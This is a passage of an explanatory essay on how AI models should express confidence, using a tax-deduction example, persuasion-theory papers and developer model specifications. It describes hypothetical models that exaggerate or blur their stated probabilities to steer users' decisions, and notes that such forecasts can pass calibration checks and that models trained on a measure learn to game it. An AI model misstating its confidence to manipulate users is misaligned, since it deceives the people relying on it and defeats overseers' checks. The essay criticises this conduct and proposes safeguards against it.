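In the second row, 60 of the 80 deductions at 75% are valid, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the company has sold 30 more claims, and the taxpayer has lost all the money the model's knowledge could have earned her. In the third row, a small calibration error is allowed. Beyond 80 claims, each percentage point of allowed ECE lets the company sell four more claims and costs the taxpayer another $400.

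When the limit is zero, Feng and Tang's problem becomes Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in economics. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver then does what is best for her given what she learns. The sender can't make her beliefs wrong on average, but can choose which cases to group together.

Feng and Tang work out the best forecaster when the limit is above zero and the forecaster's payoff depends only on what users do. It is calibrated in the middle of the range, overconfident at the high end and underconfident at the low end. They also give an efficient way to calculate this forecaster. They note that real neural networks often show a similar pattern, and suggest that their theory could explain this if the network's training loss takes the place of the company's interests. But the pattern has more ordinary explanations, so it isn't a sign that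 a model is trying to manipulate anyone.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study a more realistic sender, who has to learn from past data and may face many receivers. Their examples are fairly benign. A government might forecast growing conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a greater variety of crops, or a power company might forecast strain on the grid in a way that gets people to save electricity. They require the forecasts to be decision-calibrated, which here means that the forecasts are right on average among all the cases in which a receiver takes a given action. In symbols, for every action *a*,

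E[outcome − forecast | the receiver's best response is *a*] = 0.

If this holds to within ε, the receiver's swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L measures how strongly her payoff depends on the outcome. Within that limit, their algorithm finds nearly the best forecaster for the sender. With a single receiver, the sender does about as well as with an algorithm that was given the true distribution and used the same kind of forecasts.

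A calibration limit ensures that a taxpayer who takes forecasts at face value does at least about as well as she would without them, but it doesn't guarantee her any of the benefit. In the second row, she has no swap regret but earns $0, the same as she would without forecasts, because a typical deduction is 70% likely to be valid and she would claim none. In the third row, her swap regret is $20 per recommendation. The bound from Tang and colleagues allows up to $80, but for a choice between two actions, swap regret is at most ECE × (G + L), which is $20 here. Tang and colleagues also note that a forecaster who always gives the overall average passes the test.

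A regulator who checked only the company's ECE would therefore approve the second row. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, would reveal a problem by rising from 0.17 to 0.20. But a model that couldn't tell the 30 doubtful deductions from the good ones would also score 0.20. To distinguish these cases, the regulator would have to compare the model's stated confidence with its internal estimates, or find another model that does better on the same deductions.

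Measuring users' decisions also helps only if the decisions are scored by the users' own payoffs. The company's blurred forecasts score terribly on the taxpayer's earnings but excellently on the number of recommendations people accept, which is far easier for a company to measure.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" (OpenAI, 2025). The words "or should" cover users who ought to respond to a warning but probably won't. Under the spec, the model should also take into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, which are roughly the two quantities in the threshold rule.

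The same version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge depends on how many points each outcome is worth, which the ranking doesn't specify and somebody still has to choose. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −3 points, the model should decline to answer when it is less than 50% sure, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 3, the model should hedge up to 95%.

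Under that version, models should also use conversational phrases such as "I think" by default and avoid percentages unless someone asks. This probably makes conversation more natural, but percentages are the most useful way to express confidence to people with different thresholds.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two of them as honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz compared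 the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Under the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, such as that she might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, because that risks paternalism. A model trained for decisions would be doing something very similar if it exaggerated its confidence to get the taxpayer to claim a deduction.

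In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. That would rule out the 97% and probably the blurred 75%. The constitution also discusses whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the model, but this concerns dependence in general more than the wording of a doubtful answer. Both companies thus treat truthfulness about uncertainty as a requirement in itself. They care about users' choices but don't measure honest confidence by how good those choices are.

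### Three policies

A developer who accepts that users' decisions matter can use them in three ways. The first is to train on them directly. The second is to require the model to state its confidence truthfully, and use decisions only to improve how it presents that confidence. The third is to use decisions only for evaluation. The table shows what each policy would mean for the taxpayer who subtracts 20 points from every percentage.

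| Policy | What she sees on a 90% recommendation | What she earns | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on decisions | "97%" | $3,000, until she notices | Results for users like those in training | The truth of the number, and users with other thresholds |
| Truthful confidence, trained presentation | "90%", with the average gain of $60 spelled out | Up to $3,000, if the explanation works | Honesty, and every user's ability to apply her own threshold | Any benefit that only exaggeration could bring |
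| Evaluation only | "90%" | $0, until somebody fixes the problem | A measure that the model hasn't learned to game | Direct improvement |

The second policy could work as follows:

1. The developer trains the model to state its true probability, using a proper scoring rule and no readers.
2. For each answer, the model writes several versions with the same number. They might differ in length, in where the number appears, or in whether they explain what the number means for the user's choice.
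3. The developer rewards the versions after which readers make the best decisions by their own payoffs.
4. Other readers, who take the text literally, report what probability it conveys. If they don't arrive at the original number, the version gets no reward.

The last step is necessary because presentation can also mislead, as when a model puts "60%" at the end of a long, glowing explanation. The first step must use a proper scoring rule because a calibration limit alone would allow the company's blurred forecasts.

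This policy may achieve less than training on decisions directly. In LeClerc's experiments, explaining the reasoning behind the salting advice hardly helped, and the taxpayer might also keep subtracting her 20 points. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that descriptive messages helped people reject wrong moves without making the AI seem less confident. Developers can apparently gain a good deal from changing the presentation before they need to consider giving false numbers.

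Keeping users' decisions out of training keeps a good score informative. Once a model has trained on a measure, a high score may show only that it has learned what the measure rewards. Even without such training, a developer who tests twenty versions of a model on users' decisions and releases the best one has selected for that score, though much less intensively than reinforcement learning would. Each evaluation should therefore use new people and new questions.

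The second and third policies work well together, since one needs readers for training and the other needs different readers for testing. Training on decisions directly is easiest to defend where everyone agrees on the payoffs and errors are discovered quickly. A coding assistant for a single company might qualify, because automated tests catch many of its mistakes and the company can decide how serious the rest are. A general chatbot doesn't qualify, because the same model answers people who are curious about a drug and people who are about to take it, and it usually can't distinguish between them.
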